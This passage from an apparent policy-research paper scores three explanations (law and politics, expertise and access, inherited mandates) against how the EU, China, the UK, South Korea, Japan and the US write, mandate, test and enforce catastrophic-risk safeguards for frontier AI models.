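Governments with and without frontier developers have thus found it easier to write rules and standards than to test models, collect incident reports or control releases. Schwab and colleagues likewise found many documents but few enforceable duties.

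The assessment can't show whether cross-sector AI laws make countries better prepared. A country reaches the top tier for laws only if it has such a law and mandatory duties for general-purpose models, so countries with these laws score better by definition. General data protection and cybersecurity laws don't count, so the assessment misses many inherited mandates. Wealth is also a confounder, because the 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall and can more easily afford testing laboratories.

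### Scoring the three explanations

The table compares what happened on catastrophic risk with what each explanation predicted. "Untested" means that a condition of the prediction never arose. For example, the expertise explanation predicted that China would enforce developers' own thresholds, but its leading companies have published none. The marks for the EU, China and the United Kingdom are based on the predictions set out earlier. Those for South Korea, Japan and the United States since 2025 are based on the same reasoning, applied after the fact, so they are weaker evidence. Japan's marks are the least certain because they rest on rules for generative AI in general.

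| Place | Job | Who did it | Law and politics | Expertise and access | Inherited mandates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Writing | Legislators and independent experts; developers set thresholds | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| EU | Making obligatory | Legislators | Right | Partly | Right |
| EU | Testing | Developers, usually with outside evaluators | Partly | Right | Right |
| EU | Enforcing | AI Office, so far through requests for information | Right | Right | Partly |
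| China | Writing | State committee, as advice | Right | Wrong | Right |
| China | Making obligatory | Nobody | Wrong | Untested | Wrong |
| China | Testing | State-linked laboratories and some developers, by choice | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| China | Enforcing | Nobody | Wrong | Untested | Wrong |
| UK | Writing | Developers, with some influence from the state's testers | Wrong | Right | Partly |
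| UK | Making obligatory | Nobody | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| UK | Testing | Developers, and a state institute by agreement | Partly | Right | Right |
| UK | Enforcing | Nobody | Wrong | Untested | Right |
| South Korea | Writing | Legislators and a ministry, in general terms | Right | Partly | Partly |
| South Korea | Making obligatory | Legislators | Right | Partly | Partly |
| South Korea | Testing | Companies, reporting to the ministry | Wrong | Right | Right |
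| South Korea | Enforcing | Nobody during the grace period | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Japan | Writing | Ministries, as guidance | Right | Partly | Right |
| Japan | Making obligatory | Government, as a buyer | Partly | Wrong | Right |
| Japan | Testing | Suppliers, and a state institute by agreement | Partly | Right | Right |
| Japan | Enforcing | Government, as a buyer | Partly | Untested | Right |
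| US since 2025 | Writing | Developers; agencies for a test of hacking ability | Partly | Partly | Right |
| US since 2025 | Making obligatory | Three states, but not Congress | Partly | Right | Partly |
| US since 2025 | Testing | Developers, and federal testers by agreement | Partly | Right | Right |
| US since 2025 | Enforcing | Commerce Department, through export controls | Wrong | Partly | Right |

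In the EU, China and the United Kingdom, the explanation from American law and politics was right on three of twelve counts, partly right on four and wrong on five. It failed because neither China nor the United Kingdom required developers to guard against catastrophe. Defending the explanation on the grounds that both governments could have acted but chose not to would limit it to governments that want to act, and it would then predict very little.

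Four of the expertise explanation's predictions were right, three were partly right, two were wrong and three are untested. It predicted that Chinese developers would write frameworks for the state to copy and that the British Parliament would ratify existing ones, but neither happened. Its predictions about testing were much more accurate. In all six places, developers or suppliers do at least some of the testing, which supports the argument that access to the model matters.

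Inherited mandates gave the best predictions, with six right, four partly right and two wrong. Both wrong predictions were about China, where the internet regulator could have added weapons to its compulsory chatbot tests but did not. The score is somewhat generous because two of the six correct predictions were that nobody in Britain would act. The counts also overlap, because a rule can't be enforced unless someone has made it obligatory, so a single decision can be counted twice.

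The explanations were most likely to differ on who writes the safeguards, and each was fully right about this in only one of the three places. The law-and-politics and inherited-mandates explanations both correctly predicted that the Chinese state would write the advice, while the expertise explanation correctly predicted that developers would write Britain's safeguards. None was fully right about the EU.
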